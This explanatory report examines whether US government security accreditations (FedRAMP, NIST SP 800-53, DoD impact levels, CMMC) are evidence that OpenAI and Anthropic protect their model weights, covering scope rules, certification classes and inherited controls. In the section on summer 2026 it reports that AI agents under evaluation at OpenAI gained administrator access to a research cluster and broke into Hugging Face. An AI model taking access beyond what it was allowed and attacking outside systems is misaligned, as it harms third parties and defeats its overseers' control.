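# FedRAMP, NIST SP 800-53 and defense accreditations as evidence that AI labs protect their model weights

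## How US government security accreditation works

US government officials accredit a computer system when they decide, after an assessment, that it protects government information well enough for an agency to use it. The main scheme for commercial cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The Defense Department also has a set of impact levels for cloud services and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for its contractors' own networks. All three schemes are based on requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly its catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53.

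AI developers encounter these schemes when they sell to the government. OpenAI holds a FedRAMP certification for ChatGPT, and agencies can use Anthropic's Claude through accredited platforms owned by Amazon, Google and Palantir. The accreditations concern the government's data, but many outsiders worry more about the developers' model weights. Because developers keep much of their security private, these outsiders may be inclined to treat an official certificate as evidence about the weights too.

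### Why model weights matter

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The research organization RAND (2024) focused a study of AI security on them because they are the product of a model's expensive inputs, which are data, algorithmic work and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of reproducing them and needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture is the structure the numbers fit into, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then use the model unrestricted and unmonitored. The owner cannot undo the loss, and RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

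RAND's scale for protecting model weights defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably withstand. These are amateurs at SL1, professionals taking easy opportunities at SL2, criminal syndicates and malicious insiders at SL3, leading state cyber services in their ordinary operations at SL4, and the most capable states in their top-priority operations at SL5. Government accreditation starts instead from the information being protected and the harm that its loss would do.

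### From the statute to a list of controls

The legal basis for accreditation is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014, which updated a 2002 statute. Its central section, in GovInfo's *Federal agency responsibilities*, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting information in proportion to the harm a breach would cause. That duty also covers information others hold on the agency's behalf and systems contractors run for it. To meet the duty, agencies follow the steps in NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which are to prepare, categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and keep monitoring it.

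Agency officials categorize information and systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. They rate the harm that would follow if someone disclosed the information without permission (a loss of confidentiality), altered or destroyed it (integrity), or cut off access to it (availability). The rating is Low if the adverse effect on the organization's operations, its assets or individuals would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. High covers loss of life and damage that would leave an agency unable to perform one of its primary functions.

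For each of the three objectives, a system takes the highest rating of any information on it. One of NIST's worked examples is a power plant for a large military installation, whose control system holds sensor readings and some office records:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
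| Whole system | Low | High | High |

The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to Moderate because disclosing how the system works could do damage. A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the overall impact level at the highest of the three ratings. The plant's system is therefore High because of the risk of sabotage and outages, although its confidentiality rating is only Moderate. This matters for model weights because copying them is purely a loss of confidentiality, and an overall rating of High does not show that confidentiality was rated High.

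FIPS 199 is also an awkward fit for model weights because it rates types of information. NIST recognized that running programs need protection as well, but left them out of the rating "in the interest of simplification", on the assumption that the most sensitive data on a system gives the worst case. That assumption fails for a frontier model that summarizes routine office correspondence, because the model would be worth far more to a thief than the correspondence. An agency could raise the rating, since NIST tells officials to consider the overall national interest along with their own organization's situation. Ordinarily, though, officials weigh harm to the agency and the people it deals with, not the loss of a supplier's property.

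Once the impact level is settled, the agency selects a baseline, a preset list of controls from SP 800-53. NIST (2024) defines a control as a countermeasure that protects a system and its information or manages a privacy risk. FedRAMP has adapted the baselines for cloud services. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* counts 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High in the 2023 versions, though FedRAMP has since revised the baselines.

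For a commercial cloud product, the agency and the provider each do part of this work. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, such a product is usually a component of a federal system, not a federal system itself. The agency rates its own system and tailors its own baseline. The provider decides what kind of FedRAMP certification to pursue, puts the controls in place and pays for them. FedRAMP advises providers that already have a certification to invest in what their agency customers need and are willing to pay for. Providers may also tailor controls to put more or less weight on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so two services with the same baseline can differ in how much effort went into confidentiality.

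### Assessment, decision and monitoring

An outside firm then checks the controls. FedRAMP (2026) defines this firm as an independent assessor that the provider contracts with, so the provider pays for the examination of its own product. FedRAMP must recognize the firm beforehand and is the final assessor of the resulting package. Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors may advise the provider as long as they keep enough distance to challenge its claims and report disagreements plainly.

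FedRAMP's office is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which funds it and handles much of the government's purchasing. The office's budget is small for the job, and it fell from $22 million to $11 million in a single fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025).

The agency decides whether to use the product, and one of its senior officials accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). The White House budget office (OMB) sets policy for the program in its memorandum *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), which restates the FedRAMP statute's rule that agencies must presume an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their use. An agency can overcome this presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the assessment seriously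 deficient. The memorandum also states that FedRAMP's approval is not an endorsement of the product.

After the decision, the provider also does most of the monitoring. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, the 2026 rules require providers to report every quarter on changes, accepted vulnerabilities and incidents. Providers must also report security incidents within 15 minutes in the most serious cases and within one business day in the least serious.

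FedRAMP requires providers to report an incident only if it has compromised the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, or probably will. It defines federal customer data as agency-owned data that an agency or its users supply to the service. If an intruder copied a developer's model weights without reaching agency data or putting it at risk, the developer would not have to report the theft to FedRAMP under these definitions, although a particular contract might still require a report.

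There is reason to doubt that monitoring has worked well in practice. FedRAMP (2026) admitted in its public notices that its messages about an emergency cybersecurity directive in 2025 had systematically failed to reach providers because of neglected inboxes and ticketing systems. It now tests the inboxes each quarter. In the July 2026 test, 652 certified services responded and ten did not, even after repeated messages, so FedRAMP began the process of revoking those ten certifications. FedRAMP also called monthly vulnerability scanning "insufficient", though most services on the older certification route still relied on it.

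### What FedRAMP, the impact levels and CMMC each certify

FedRAMP covers the assessment step, so that many agencies can reuse one result. OMB created it in 2011 and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. It protects federal customer data, and it certifies a specific packaged product, called a cloud service offering, not the company that sells it. A developer's weights are not federal customer data unless an agency uploads them. The controls may still protect the weights if they sit on the machines that handle agency data, depending on how the assessor draws the scope.

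The Defense Department's impact levels serve a similar purpose for military information. Each is a grade that a cloud service must reach before it may hold a given type of defense data, from IL2 for public data to IL6 for secret data. FIPS 199 uses "impact level" differently, to mean a rating of harm from Low to High.

CMMC applies to the contractor itself and protects government information that the company holds on its own network for defense work. This is mainly controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which law or policy requires holders to protect. A company can have a certified cloud product or a CMMC-certified corporate network without having the other. The distinction matters for an AI developer because researchers may keep copies of the weights on internal systems that customers never use.

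### The 2026 change of names

FedRAMP renamed most of its central concepts in its Consolidated Rules for 2026, published on June 24, 2026, so anyone who looks up an AI product's status today will find both old and new terms. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the terms changed because far too many people, in government and outside it, had long believed wrongly that a "FedRAMP authorization" meant the whole federal government had accepted a product's risk. The reasons in the table come from that page and from FedRAMP's definitions.

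| Old term | New term | FedRAMP's reason |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP certification | People confused it with an agency's ATO |
| Impact levels Low, Moderate, High | Classes A, B, C, D | Agencies must rate their own systems separately |
| Third-party assessment organization (3PAO) | Independent assessor, or independent assessment service | The statute uses this wording, and firms also sold advice under the 3PAO name |
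| Continuous monitoring | Ongoing certification | The old phrase had come to mean vulnerability scans |

Class A is a new entry grade for commercial products that already have a recognized outside audit. Classes B, C and D replaced Low, Moderate and High. FedRAMP will keep showing the old labels in parentheses, as in "Class C (Moderate)", until December 31, 2026, according to MAD Security's *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years*.

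The rules take effect on different dates for different providers, depending partly on which of two routes a provider takes. The older route, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x, which FedRAMP announced in 2025, relies mainly on measured results. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* gives most of the dates, and the notices give the December 2026 date.

| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | The rules take effect, and new 20x applicants must follow them |
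| December 7, 2026 | Rules on finding, fixing and reporting vulnerabilities bind all certified services, with a grace period to March 7, 2027 |
| January 1, 2027 | New Rev5 applicants must follow the rules, and general enforcement begins for services that already hold certification |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP accepts no new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not fully follow the rules lose certification |
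| December 31, 2028 | The 2026 rules expire by this date at the latest |

Existing certifications from Rev5, the older, document-heavy route, stay active until at least the end of 2028. Class D, the top class, is behind the others on the 20x route. As of July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot it there late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027. Until then, a provider that wants Class D has to use Rev5 and find an agency to sponsor it.

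### What a certification class measures

On its marketplace, the public list of certified products, FedRAMP describes the classes as "reflecting documentation and ongoing reporting requirements". It is easy to read them instead as security levels, with Class D more secure than Class C. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises cloud providers, told clients that the classes represent "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service".

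FedRAMP defines a class as the category of assurance that a service supplies to its government customers, from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D. Assurance here means evidence about security and the provider's commitment to keep supplying it. FedRAMP's guidance says that a class shows how much assurance a provider gives, "not the level of security or protection provided". It adds that many services with world-class security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices in line with their commercial ones. Schellman, an assessment firm, illustrates the difference between classes with a requirement that a Class D provider might have to recheck every few hours and a Class B provider only once a month.

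The law firm's interpretation is therefore wrong, though FedRAMP did much to cause the mistake. Its July 2026 announcement said that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level", while its guidance warns agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for impact levels.

FedRAMP has also overstated the correction. In preview text for the new rules, it called the classes "unrelated to the overall security" of a service, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its material. Classes on the Rev5 route still use the old control baselines, and the 2023 High baseline had more than two and a half times as many controls as the Low one. Class A applicants don't need a recent assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized firm, but FedRAMP (2026) requires one from the previous three months for Classes B, C and D. FedRAMP's guidance on classes also lets agencies use them as a quick gauge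 of a provider's general investment in security. A high class is therefore some evidence of a serious security program, but it is poor evidence for ranking one service above another, and it has never specified which attackers a service could keep out.

The extra assurance at Classes C and D consists largely of information that providers give to agencies and, as FedRAMP notes, would typically never share with private customers. The public therefore sees a service's class letter but generally not the evidence behind it. Even that evidence concerns the security of data that agencies put into the service. The model weights, the developer's most valuable asset, are not agency data, and there are often further copies on machines that no agency uses.

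## ChatGPT's FedRAMP certification: what it asserts and which machines it covers

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a "FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization" for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform. ChatGPT Enterprise is the chatbot version sold to organizations, and the API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to the models. In the terms FedRAMP adopted that June, this is a Class C certification on the newer 20x route. FedRAMP's marketplace entry shows the service as certified from January 9, 2026, and lists one agency letter authorizing its use.

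OpenAI presented the certification as a way for agencies to use its most powerful models, which then included GPT-5.5, for work such as research, drafting, translation and software development. Its announcement does not mention protecting model weights. The certification could still be evidence that OpenAI protects them, depending on what the officials vouched for and which of OpenAI's machines the assessment covered.

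### What FedRAMP and an agency each vouch for

OpenAI took FedRAMP's program path, in which FedRAMP's director signs the certification and no agency has to sponsor the product. According to FedRAMP's published copy of the OMB memorandum on FedRAMP, that signature means that FedRAMP assessed the service's security, found that it met FedRAMP's requirements, and considers it acceptable for agency officials to reuse the result.

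That is a fairly narrow statement, and a draft of FedRAMP's scope rule is narrower still. It defines an authorization as certification that a service has completed a process "to collect essential security information" for agencies to use in their own decisions (FedRAMP, 2025). By this definition, FedRAMP mainly vouches for a body of evidence. It does make one judgment about risk, because the memorandum leaves the director to decide how much risk to agencies and their information is acceptable in anything that carries the FedRAMP label.

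The agency issues the ATO. Suppose a department wants its staff to summarize grant applications with ChatGPT. One of its senior officials reads OpenAI's package, considers how sensitive the applications are, and decides whether the department can accept the remaining risk. The official must also review things FedRAMP did not see, such as the department's own accounts and settings. FedRAMP pointed out in the draft that the system an agency authorizes always includes more than the cloud service.

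The official remains responsible after signing. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency must notify FedRAMP if a provider's regular reports raise concerns serious enough that the agency might stop using the service. OpenAI acknowledged this division of labor in its announcement, describing use of the product as "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions".

A statutory rule called the "presumption of adequacy" connects the two decisions by requiring agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. The department with the grant applications should therefore work from OpenAI's existing assessment instead of commissioning its own.

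Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment is presumed adequate only for an agency's decision about its own use, and the agency must still protect its information. According to the OMB memorandum, the presumption applies only at or below the impact level that the provider was assessed for, and only while the provider keeps meeting its ongoing obligations. The section that creates the presumption is due for repeal on December 23, 2027, five years after it became law.

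An agency that thought the theft of OpenAI's weights would endanger its mission could try to invoke the "demonstrable need" exception and demand better protection for them before signing. The memorandum gives a more ordinary example of such a need, legal requirements specific to the agency's use of the system. FedRAMP's director then decides whether the request justifies spending FedRAMP's resources on a revised package.

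The certification covers a product, not the company, so neither official signs for OpenAI's offices, research systems or unreleased models unless they fall within the assessment scope.

Neither official certifies that the service could resist a particular kind of attacker. The OMB memorandum does direct FedRAMP to adjust its control baselines using an analysis of the most salient threats, prepared with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and it allows for "red team" exercises in which experts imitate an adversary. But these measures affect which controls FedRAMP requires and how it checks them, so there is no way to convert a Class C certification into one of RAND's security levels.

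### The scope rule, clause by clause

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) determines which machines an assessment covers. The wording of its central rule, MAS-CSO-IIR, matters a good deal for model weights.

It begins by requiring providers to identify "a set of information resources to assess". FedRAMP takes the term "information resources" from federal law, where it includes personnel, equipment and funds as well as information technology, and applies it to everything from company policies to source code. An assessment can therefore cover employees and procedures. A file of model weights is also an information resource, but the provider only has to include it if it meets one of two tests.

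One test is whether the resource is "likely to handle federal customer data". Handling means doing anything with information, including receiving, viewing, processing, storing or sending it. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which FedRAMP doesn't define numerically.

A resource is also covered if it is likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the federal customer data that the service handles. This includes machines that never handle agency data but could give someone access to it, such as a server that checks administrators' passwords.

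The sentence ends with the statement that this set of resources "is the cloud service offering", so the scope and the certified product are the same thing. If OpenAI leaves a machine out of the scope, that machine isn't certified, whatever brand name its users see.

Under a note to the rule, the provider determines and maintains all aspects of the offering, in accordance with FedRAMP's rules, and documents them in its package. The provider must include all resources that meet either test, and the independent assessor or FedRAMP can object to an omission. Still, providers are under pressure to keep the scope narrow. FedRAMP introduces the rules as a way to avoid "unnecessary review of components that do not affect the offering's security". Schellman tells its clients that the rules give the provider "scoping authority", and that FedRAMP does not want providers to spend money hardening services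 that could not affect federal data.

Several companion rules fill in the details:

- Providers must document how information flows through the offering, and may assign different security categories to different parts of it.
- If the offering depends on another company's service that could affect federal customer data, the provider must explain how it uses that service and how it limits the risk.
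- Software that agencies install on their own computers is generally outside FedRAMP altogether. This would probably exclude the command-line coding tool that OpenAI offers to government customers, though not the servers that the tool contacts.
- Providers may add a supplement about resources outside the offering, as long as they mark it clearly as uncertified.

The 2026 wording applies to existing certifications from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until the first independent assessment that starts after that date. OpenAI's package is older than that wording, but its announcement refers to a Minimum Assessment Scope, so OpenAI evidently followed an earlier version of the rule. The 2025 draft had the same two tests but applied them to "federal information", a wider term for information created, collected or kept by or for the government. Weights that a company trains for general sale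 would not count under either term, so the change of wording probably makes little difference here.

### Six assets under the rule

OpenAI keeps the details of its certification's scope in a trust portal for agencies and does not publish them. The results below are inferences from applying the 2026 rule to OpenAI's public statements about the product, except for the address that government requests must use, which OpenAI has stated.

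| Asset | Probably in scope? | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served copy of the weights | Yes | The model processes every agency prompt | Inference |
| Government API endpoint | Yes | It receives every agency request to the API | OpenAI's published requirement, read with the rule |
| Staff login system | Yes, at least partly | An administrator's login could open the way to agency data | Inference |
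| Software build pipeline | Yes, at least partly | Tampered software could expose or alter agency data | Inference |
| Training cluster | Probably not | OpenAI does not train on this customer data | Inference, and the least certain |
| Checkpoints of unreleased models | No | They neither handle agency data nor affect it | Inference |

**The served copy of the weights** is the one loaded on the machines that answer agency prompts. A model produces an answer by running the prompt through its weights, which seems to count as handling in any ordinary sense of the word. Even if only the server handles the prompt and the weights are just a file it consults, the weights would still be covered under the integrity test, because someone who altered them could corrupt the answers that agencies receive.

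The certification doesn't necessarily cover copies of the weights other than the one being served. OpenAI presumably loads that copy from a central store. If its servers check the file's cryptographic fingerprint each time they load it, they would detect any tampering with the stored copy, and OpenAI could argue that the store is unlikely to affect agency data. The check would not stop someone from copying the file.

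**The government endpoint** is the web address to which agencies' software sends its requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* instructs customers to use this address for all supported methods and models. The endpoint handles federal customer data, but outsiders can't tell how much of the infrastructure behind it is separate from what commercial customers use. OpenAI describes the government version of ChatGPT as "a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise" with additional access restrictions, and it will not convert an existing commercial workspace into a government one. All of this could be true whether government customers have dedicated servers or share them with commercial customers.

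**The staff login system** would matter because an intruder who impersonated an administrator might read agency conversations. OpenAI could limit how much of the system is in scope by giving the people who run the government service their own accounts and sign-in process. If OpenAI rents the system from another company, the companion rule on third parties applies.

An attacker who controlled the **build pipeline**, the tools that turn programmers' code into running software, could insert code that sends agency prompts elsewhere. Here too, OpenAI might include only the part that produces the government service.

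It is harder to say whether **the training cluster** is in scope. OpenAI does not train models on these customers' data, so the cluster should not handle any of it. But training produces the weights that the service later runs, and someone who interfered with training could plant a hidden behavior that affects the answers an agency gets. A strict assessor could call that a likely effect on integrity. I expect most providers to consider it too remote, because the same reasoning would bring much of their research operations into scope, and FedRAMP wrote the rules to prevent that kind of expansion.

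The certification most clearly excludes checkpoints of unreleased models, which are saved copies of those models' weights. Copying one would not make any agency's data less safe. Yet these may be OpenAI's most valuable weights, because no competitor has been able to try the models.

### Whether the assurance carries over

The certification could be evidence about how OpenAI protects its weights because the company's products and research probably share some resources, as companies don't usually build separate systems for each. If researchers and administrators sign in through the same login system, an assessor who tests it for FedRAMP is also testing one of the barriers around the research copies of the weights. The same reasoning applies to the build pipeline and to staff screening, since personnel count as information resources. Stolen logins and tampered software are plausible ways to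 reach weights as well as customer data.

The argument is stronger for the copy of the weights that serves agencies, because it sits on machines that process their prompts. A control that keeps intruders off those machines protects everything on them, including the weights, even if the assessor wasn't considering them. If the government and commercial services merged, this protection would cover more of OpenAI's business. FedRAMP has now removed the requirement to ask the government's permission for changes. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes that requirement as one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions.

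One can object that FedRAMP protects the customer's data and that nobody ever tests whether the weights stay secret. Both tests in the scope rule refer to federal customer data. FedRAMP also rates vulnerabilities by their potential impact on the agencies that use the service, and it reserves its worst customer-impact rating for problems that interrupt the service for most users or compromise most federal customer data. A flaw that let someone copy the weights from a certified server without touching any prompts would still count as a vulnerability, but its rating would probably be low, so the provider would have less reason under FedRAMP to fix it quickly.

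Under FedRAMP's guidance, whether an agency needs a certified service at all also depends on the sensitivity of the agency's information. The guidance gives the example of an AI coding assistant such as Claude Code or ChatGPT. Using the assistant on an agency's private code falls within FedRAMP, while using it on public code does not, even though the weights are identical and would be worth just as much to a thief in both cases.

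A company could protect agency data well and its model weights poorly. Suppose every researcher there had permission to download the weights of its best model from an internal store, but none could reach agency conversations. An outsider worried about theft would be alarmed, but an assessor who followed the scope rule might have nothing to report, because the store is outside the certified product and holds no agency data.

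That example also shows the main weakness in the carry-over argument. A login system establishes who someone is but does not by itself limit which files that person may copy, and OpenAI sets those permissions separately for each system. An assessor could therefore find the shared login system excellent without learning anything about who can download a checkpoint. OpenAI's "additional access restrictions" for the government service are another reason for caution, because they suggest that the assessed environment is better guarded than others at the company.

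I think the certification is decent evidence that OpenAI has ordinary defenses against intruders for the copy that serves agencies, and that someone outside the company has examined them. For the copies used in research, it is only weak evidence of general competence. How weak depends on how much OpenAI shares between the two environments, which the public cannot check.

The secrecy of weights would directly concern FedRAMP in one situation. If an agency could fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on the agency's own examples, some of the agency's information might end up in the resulting weights, and stealing them could expose federal customer data. OpenAI does not list fine-tuning among its API methods for government customers. If it added training on such data, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) would class this as a "transformative" change, which requires at least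 30 business days' notice.

OpenAI could also settle much of the disagreement by using the optional supplement to tell agencies who has access to the weights and which login and build systems the research environment shares with the certified product. FedRAMP would not certify that material, but agencies would have it in writing.

### The summer of 2026

Events that July tested the carry-over argument. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the events did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of OpenAI's products. This is the company's own account, though it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its findings.

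If the account is right, the incident did not contradict the certification, because FedRAMP had certified a product that protects agency data and that data was unharmed. The research cluster was probably outside the certification's scope, in which case neither FedRAMP nor any agency had vouched for it.

For the same reason, the incident counts against a strong version of the carry-over argument. OpenAI's research infrastructure had serious weaknesses even though the company held a current certification, with whatever shared systems and screening that involved. I think this evidence is limited, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI's research environment under reduced safeguards, and an outside thief would not start there. Administrator access to a cluster is also different from theft of weights, which OpenAI's post does not describe. Still, anyone who took the April announcement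 as a sign that OpenAI's research systems were secure would have been wrong within three months.

FedRAMP's reporting rules would not necessarily have required OpenAI to tell agencies about the incident, either, because those rules concern agency data. The 2026 rules also drop the requirement to report incidents that involve only a "potential" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on July 21.

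Two days later, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, cited the incident at an industry event as evidence that providers must prepare for attacks that move at the speed of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). Waterman argued that companies that cannot fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies. This is a sensible lesson for anyone who holds government data. Faster patching would also help protect weights on the same machines, but it would not bring a research cluster into the certification's scope.

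In early August, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to government users through the certified ChatGPT Enterprise. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that one of these models had been involved in the attack weeks before the release.

The release did not require a new certification. The change rules list "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an "adaptive" change, provided the addition does not expose federal customer data to new services. The provider notifies FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days of finishing such a change. The notice must include an impact analysis and a summary of any new risks the provider has identified, but the change does not need government approval. These rules were still optional for OpenAI in August. However, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier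 version for the 20x pilot, already let providers make most significant changes without advance approval. It left agency officials to account for that risk when they authorized a service. OpenAI had said in April that it would use this process to expand the product's features.

The certification that agencies relied on in August was based on an assessment of the service, and FedRAMP had issued it before GPT-5.6 was part of that service. It did not evaluate the new model's behavior or cover the history of its weights. Before the release, all copies of those weights were presumably outside the certification's scope. Afterward, the copy that answered agency prompts was probably inside it, but any copies that remained on research systems were still outside, and a thief could use those just as well.

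FedRAMP can slow such a release by requiring a provider to delay significant changes, or to submit them for approval, as a condition of a formal corrective action plan or other agreement. But it is doubtful that the July incident gave FedRAMP grounds to do so if the machines involved were never part of the certified product.

On August 26, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening safeguards across its research infrastructure and "further controlling access to model weights", citing the July incident and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. Of the measures OpenAI announced that summer, this was the most relevant to theft, and the company decided on it voluntarily. The research systems are probably outside the certification's scope, in which case no FedRAMP assessor will check whether OpenAI has carried out the measure.

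## Claude on Amazon, Google and Palantir platforms: accreditation inherited from the host

US agencies can use Anthropic's Claude under a higher class of FedRAMP certification than ChatGPT has. Amazon, Google and Palantir hold that certification, each for a platform on which Claude runs. Anthropic does not hold it, and the services it runs on its own commercial infrastructure still had no FedRAMP certification in autumn 2026. The value of Claude's accreditations as evidence about its weights therefore depends first on which company the assessors examined.

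### The ways an agency can get Claude

The table is based on Anthropic's *Claude for government*, a product page whose text dates from after September 25, 2026, except for the IL2 entry, which comes from Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025). "High" is the older label for Class D, and "Moderate" is the older label for Class C.

| Route | Accreditation | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
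| Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | Amazon |
| Amazon Bedrock in AWS's ordinary US regions | FedRAMP Moderate | Amazon |
| Amazon Bedrock in the AWS Secret region | IL6 | Amazon |
| Google Vertex AI with Assured Workloads | FedRAMP High and IL2 | Google |
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Palantir |
| Claude Enterprise | None (FedRAMP Moderate pending) | Anthropic is the applicant |
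| Anthropic's own API | None | No one |

Amazon sells access to AI models in its cloud (AWS) through Bedrock, and Google does so in its own cloud through Vertex AI. GovCloud is the part of AWS meant for government work, and Assured Workloads is a Google option that adds compliance controls. Amazon also offers Claude in its Top Secret regions. For classified work, Anthropic supplies separate "Gov" models built for national security customers.

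Claude's accreditation depends on where the model runs. It comes with FedRAMP Moderate in an ordinary AWS region and FedRAMP High in GovCloud. When customers run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through their own cloud accounts, Anthropic lists its status as "follows your region".

Anthropic is seeking a FedRAMP Moderate certification for Claude Enterprise through the newer 20x route. Anthropic reports that FedRAMP's marketplace lists the application as "in process" and gives no date for a decision. This entry could reveal more about Anthropic than any other in the table, because Claude Enterprise runs on the company's own commercial infrastructure. Certification would put Anthropic in roughly the position OpenAI reached in early 2026.

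Until then, outside evidence about that infrastructure comes from private audits. Anthropic has reports and certificates under two common commercial schemes, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It also has a letter from an outside firm attesting that Claude Enterprise meets NIST SP 800-171, the requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). In July 2026, Anthropic answered a question about using Claude for CUI with "Yes" and cited the letter first. Its current, more careful answer explains that the letter is neither a government authorization nor a CMMC certification, and that customers must judge for themselves whether it is enough. Customers can read the letter only under a nondisclosure agreement.

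### Claude for Government and Palantir's FedStart

Claude for Government is the route that most resembles a certification of Anthropic. Anthropic sells the product, bills for it and calls it "Anthropic's FedRAMP-High authorized product". But the product relies on FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other companies run their software inside Palantir's accredited environment instead of building and certifying their own. Palantir announced Anthropic's participation in an April 2025 press release, which BigDATAwire published as *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application* (2025).

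FedRAMP's official entry for the certification, *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, names Palantir as the provider and gives the class as D (High) on the older Rev5 route. It dates the certification to November 19, 2024, five months before Palantir announced the arrangement with Anthropic, so FedRAMP almost certainly did not base its original decision on an examination of Claude for Government. The entry also lists six authorizations and 23 reuses, but these are for Palantir's whole service and do not show how many agencies use Claude.

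However, an independent assessor, Schellman, did examine the arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*. In July 2026, Anthropic expanded the product under the same certification, adding Claude Code and Cowork, a tool that works on files on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), FedRAMP requires a formal notice of the change, and customers can read that notice and a summary of a penetration test under a nondisclosure agreement.

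Under the 2025 plan, Google Cloud would host the application, and the product could run the model on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. If Anthropic still works this way, the weights used to answer an agency's prompts are in one of those two services, and Anthropic sells the product under Palantir's certification.

According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, an employee signs in through the agency's identity provider, which checks staff accounts. The desktop application sends the prompt to a dedicated Claude for Government service, which passes it to a model inside the certified environment. The conversation is stored only on the employee's computer. Employees can still sign in and send prompts if the agency blocks all of claude.ai and anthropic.com. A personal Claude account cannot sign in to the government service.

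Separating Claude for Government from Anthropic's other systems is good for the agency, but it makes the certification weaker evidence about those other systems. The argument that ChatGPT's certification is evidence about research copies of the weights depended on shared systems, such as staff logins. The fewer such systems Claude for Government shares with the rest of Anthropic, the less an assessor learns about the rest by testing it.

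### How a product inherits a control

A product inherits a control when its provider counts the control as met because the underlying platform meets it. Some controls are inherited in full, while others are split between the platform and its customer. The software company Atlassian, for example, publishes a division of duties for its government cloud in which it handles the entire family of security training controls. Its customers must configure their own identity providers to limit failed login attempts, which is control AC-7 in NIST's catalog.

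To stop attackers from guessing passwords, AC-7 requires a limit on consecutive failed logins and an automatic response when someone exceeds it, such as locking the account. In Claude for Government, the agency and several companies are each responsible for protecting some of the logins. The exact division is in documents that agencies receive, so the one below is inferred from how the product works and assumes that Google still hosts the application.

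| Organization | Whose failed logins it limits | Who was assessed, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for the machines | Its own administrators | Google, by the assessor for its own certification |
| Palantir, for the platform | Staff who run the platform | Palantir, by Schellman |
| Anthropic, for the application | Staff who run Claude for Government | Anthropic's part of the service, by Schellman |
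| The agency | Employees who use Claude | The agency, under its own process |

The assessments build on each other in order:

1. Google's assessor tests the login limit for the people who administer Google's machines, and Google obtains a certification.
2. Palantir builds its platform on those machines. In its own package it marks Google's part of AC-7 as inherited, so Schellman can rely on Google's certification for that part and test what Palantir added.
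3. Anthropic puts its application on the platform. If its staff sign in through Palantir's login system, Anthropic inherits the limit there too. If they use a separate system, Schellman has to test that one.
4. The agency receives a list of the duties left to it, sets a limit for its own employees, and checks it before an official signs the authorization to operate.

The agency's step is easy to neglect because the product is already certified. A guide by Databricks (2024), a data company whose product can also run on GovCloud, lists what customers must do themselves for FedRAMP High, starting with turning on a "compliance security profile". An agency that skipped this would be using a certified product in a configuration that falls short of the one assessed. Anthropic publishes a secure configuration guide for Claude for Government for the same reason.

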